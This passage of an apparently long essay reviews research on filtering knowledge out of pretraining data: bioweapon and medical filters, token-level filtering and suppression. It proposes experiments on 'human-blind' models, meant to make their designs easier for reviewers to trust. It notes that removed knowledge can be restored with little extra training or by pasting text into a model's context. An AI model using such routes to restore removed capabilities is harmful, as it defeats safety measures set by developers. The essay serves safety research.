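To test their filter for knowledge of biological weapons, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what it had removed. On questions about the background to such weapons, the filtered models scored close to chance, and their unrelated knowledge hardly changed. They stayed behind the unfiltered model even after further training on 300 million tokens of the dangerous material. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

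O'Brien and colleagues then wrote questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked them with and without the abstract in view. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost matched the unfiltered model with it. This supports the argument that people can write a specification that contains what a model without knowledge of people needs, because the filtered model used facts it had never learned. It also means that anyone could give such a model knowledge of persuasion by pasting in a chapter on it. But each abstract contained the answer, so the task was closer to careful reading than to design.

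Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, also trained models in matched pairs. They replaced the removed text with text from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number of examples. Their filter lowered accuracy on questions related to weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. If a filter for text about people behaved the same way, it would mainly hurt subjects that mix people with technology, such as medicine and much of engineering.

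### Removing medicine but keeping biology

The experiment closest to the missing test separated two overlapping subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that knew biology but no medicine. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

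Rathi and Radford first labelled individual tokens as medical or not. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. One language model described each feature and another judged whether the description was medical, which left about 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these very strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so all three words in "insert the catheter" would count. Running this on the whole training text would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

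They compared two ways of using such a classifier. Document filtering throws out every page that is mostly medical. Token filtering keeps the page and either replaces its medical tokens with a blank marker or lets the model read them without training it to predict them. The difference matters because medical text is scattered, and only about 23% of the pages had no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so document filtering discarded as much harmless text as medical text.

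When medical tokens were hidden from the largest model during training, its grasp of medical writing was so poor that a model trained on unfiltered text could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their ability in biology but caused no detectable loss in other sciences or the humanities.

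The filtered models often gave nonsensical answers to ordinary health questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one model answered bullying, peer pressure and social media. Rathi and Radford had filtered out medicine but not psychology, psychiatry or public health, so this model was nearly the reverse of a human-blind one. It had no knowledge of the disease and answered from its knowledge of people instead.

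Their results also suggest how a human-blind model might learn to hand questions over. After some extra training, models that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. That would help with a question about grief, but not with one about how far ahead a driver needs to see. Every word in that question also appears in physics problems, so the model would calculate the braking distance.

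### Training a model to be bad at a subject

Filters always miss something, so Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a method they call suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the model to predict some of the removed medical pages worse.

The table gives their results for models of about a billion parameters. The first two columns show how much worse each model did than an unfiltered model on medical and biology questions, measured by the probability it gave to the right answers. Higher numbers mean more damage. The third column is the biology damage divided by the medical damage. The last column is the number of tokens of medical text it took to bring the model's grasp of medical writing back to the unfiltered level.

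| Method | Damage to medicine | Damage to biology | Biology ÷ medicine | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 2.09 million |

Suppression damaged biology more than document filtering alone did, but much less in proportion to the medicine it removed. That proportion was about 0.26 at the smallest model size and fell as the models grew. Token filtering looks worse for biology here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment, perhaps because the probability of the right answer is a finer measure than a multiple-choice score.

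The spillover depended heavily on training details. Modern training methods use a running record of past adjustments to set the size of the next one. In one comparison, the damage to the model's grasp of biology papers was about 45 times as great when ordinary training and suppression shared one record as when they had separate records. Classifier errors also matter more, because the model learns to get wrong any biology page that the classifier mistakes for medicine. And 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model read in training, so a determined person could still restore its medical knowledge with little computation.

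### Why people are harder to remove

Rathi and Radford defined medicine mostly by the topics in existing medical exams. Researchers have no comparable exam that covers everything a model might know about people.

Anthropic, the AI company, illustrates the difficulty with a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what she believes, what he wants and what the story's author intends. Even if a developer left out fiction, other text would still contain predictions about people, such as a physics textbook's warning that students often forget friction.

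Technical documents often put the human and the physical part into one sentence, and deleting the human part can change what the rest means. These are invented examples:

| Document | Original | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Accident report | The pilot, who had switched off the warning horn, landed with the wheels up. | The aircraft landed with the wheels up. |
| Clinical note | Blood pressure is 178/104 on the full dose, which she stopped taking two weeks ago. | Blood pressure is 178/104 on the full dose. |
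| Design manual | Fix the guard with screws that need a special tool, because operators remove guards that slow them down. | Fix the guard with screws that need a special tool. |

The filtered accident report suggests a mechanical fault, and the filtered clinical note suggests that the drug doesn't work. A model that read thousands of such notes would learn false pharmacology. The instruction in the design manual is still correct, but the reason for it is gone, so a model looking for savings might replace the special screws with ordinary ones. Removing medicine from biology seems less likely to cause such errors, since a description of how a cell divides usually makes sense without the paragraph on cancer.

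A developer could avoid the false lessons by letting the model read the human words without training it to predict them. Rathi and Radford point out that the model may still learn useful things about the forbidden subject, since it needs those words as context to predict what follows. They also cite earlier work in which a model learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English pages. Remarks about what people want are far more common in English text than French phrases are.

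Earlier attempts to filter out toxic language suggest another problem. Models trained on less of it became worse at recognising it and harder to train not to produce it. Rathi and Radford attribute this to the fact that toxic remarks use ordinary words in a different way, so a model that has never seen one still knows all the words. Flattery and veiled threats also use ordinary words, so filtering may work well on the facts in a psychology textbook but poorly on the skill of persuasion, which is what worries supporters of human-blind models.

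Labelling mistakes would also be more common. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, though the model then learned everything else somewhat less well. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien's team used catches 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. A classifier for knowledge of people that made as many false alarms would discard a great deal of engineering text.

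Shilov and colleagues have a method that tolerates bad labels better than filtering does. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and let clearly labelled examples change only that part. Unlabelled text can change the whole network, but any unwanted material in it still tends to change mostly the reserved part, which the developers erase after training. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and it preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering would have for the same loss of biology. Training took about 6% more computation. A developer could label psychology textbooks and sales manuals and hope that whatever else the model learned about people ended up in the reserved part too. Erasing that part might also remove what the model knows about reaction times and lifting limits.

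### How much of a professional exam is about people

Licensing exams give a rough idea of how much a doctor or an engineer needs to know about people, because their organisers publish what share of the questions each subject gets. In recent outlines of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, communication and interpersonal skills make up 6% to 9% of Step 1, which covers the basic sciences. Ethics, professional conduct and patient safety make up 10% to 15% of the written part of Step 2, which covers clinical knowledge.

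A human-blind model could get most of those questions wrong and still pass. If it got 90% of the others right and guessed among five answers on the remaining 15%, it would score 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 20, or about 80%, well above the pass mark of around 60%.

Engineers in the United States usually begin by taking the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which has a separate version for each main branch. In the version for industrial engineers, 8 to 12 of the 110 questions cover human factors, ergonomics and safety. The civil engineering version has no such section. Its 5 to 8 questions on engineering economics are mostly about interest, depreciation and comparing costs, and candidates can answer them without knowing what people will buy. Candidates also get a handbook that contains the stopping distance formula and the NIOSH lifting equation. They have to use these correctly, but they don't have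 to know that drivers hesitate or that a twisted back is weaker. In this respect, they are in much the same position as a human-blind model working from a specification.

These shares probably understate how much knowledge of people matters, especially in medicine. The answer to a question filed under heart disease may depend on the patient having stopped taking the tablets. Written exams also test what is easy to test in writing. The medical exam once included a day of consultations with actors playing patients, but the organisers dropped it in 2021. Bean and colleagues found almost no relation between models' scores on exam questions and how well people did when using those models. The outlines show that a human-blind model could pass, but not how useful it would be afterwards.

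### A test that would settle more of the argument

A better test would train three models of the same size: one on ordinary text, one on text with the knowledge of people removed, and one on text with the same amount removed at random. The third would show how much of any difference comes from having less training text. Before comparing the models on technical work, the researchers would have to check that the filter worked, for instance by asking each model to predict people's choices in the psychology experiments that Oh and Gobet collected.

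The technical questions should be new, so that no model has been trained on the answers. Some would require no knowledge of people, and the others would each require one of the four kinds: bodies and senses, attention and error, behaviour in use and in markets, or persuasion and strategy. Each question would have two versions, identical except that one would include the relevant fact about people.

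For example, one version of a question might ask which of two smoke alarms a landlord should install for three years. Alarm A detects 99% of fires and gives a false alarm every week. Alarm B detects 90% and gives one false alarm a year. The other version would add that tenants disconnect an alarm after its third false alarm. Alarm A would then work for three weeks out of 156 and detect about 2% of fires, while alarm B would detect 90%. A model that chose A without this fact and B with it would lack the fact but could use it when given it.

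Supporters and critics of human-blind models should expect different results. In this table of invented scores, the unfiltered model gets 80% of every kind of question right, with or without the fact.

| Kind of question | Filtered model, fact missing | Fact supplied, as supporters expect | Fact supplied, as critics expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people involved | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Bodies and senses | 60% | 78% | 76% |
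| Attention and error | 50% | 76% | 60% |
| Use and markets | 45% | 72% | 52% |
| Persuasion and strategy | 30% | 40% | 32% |

The useful figure is the share of the loss that the supplied fact recovers. For attention and error, it would be (76 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 87%, if supporters are right, and 33% if critics are. Both sides would probably expect little recovery on persuasion, which few technical tasks need, although designing a convincing placebo does. Shah might also expect a lower score on questions that don't involve people, because he thinks a system learns general reasoning most easily from people. Comparison with the randomly filtered model would help show whether he is right.

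Two additions would make the test harder to pass by careful reading. The researchers could tell the model how people respond to one design and ask about another, such as an alarm with a button that silences it for ten minutes. The disconnection rule does not cover that case, so the model would have to predict how people would respond. The researchers could also let the model ask for information before answering. A model that asked how tenants react to false alarms would have noticed that something was missing, which the road engineer's formula does not show.

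To detect a difference of five percentage points between two models that each score around 70%, the researchers would need about 1,300 questions of each kind, by the rule that designers of clinical trials use to decide how many patients to enroll. They could use fewer because every model would answer the same questions. Filtering takes little compute, so the size of the models is a bigger obstacle. Rathi and Radford found that even their largest model did poorly on medical questions when it learned from ordinary web pages, so they switched to educational ones. An experiment can't show that filtering harms a model's engineering if the model couldn't do engineering before, so a convincing test would probably need models much larger than any in these experiments.

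The technical scores would address only half of the disagreement. Supporters want human-blind models because reviewers could trust their work more, and researchers could test that too. They could reward each model for designs that reviewers approve, without planting any flaws, and have a separate team examine the approved designs thoroughly. If reviewers approved as many bad designs from the filtered model as from the unfiltered one, removing the knowledge would not have improved safety, however well the model did on the smoke alarms.
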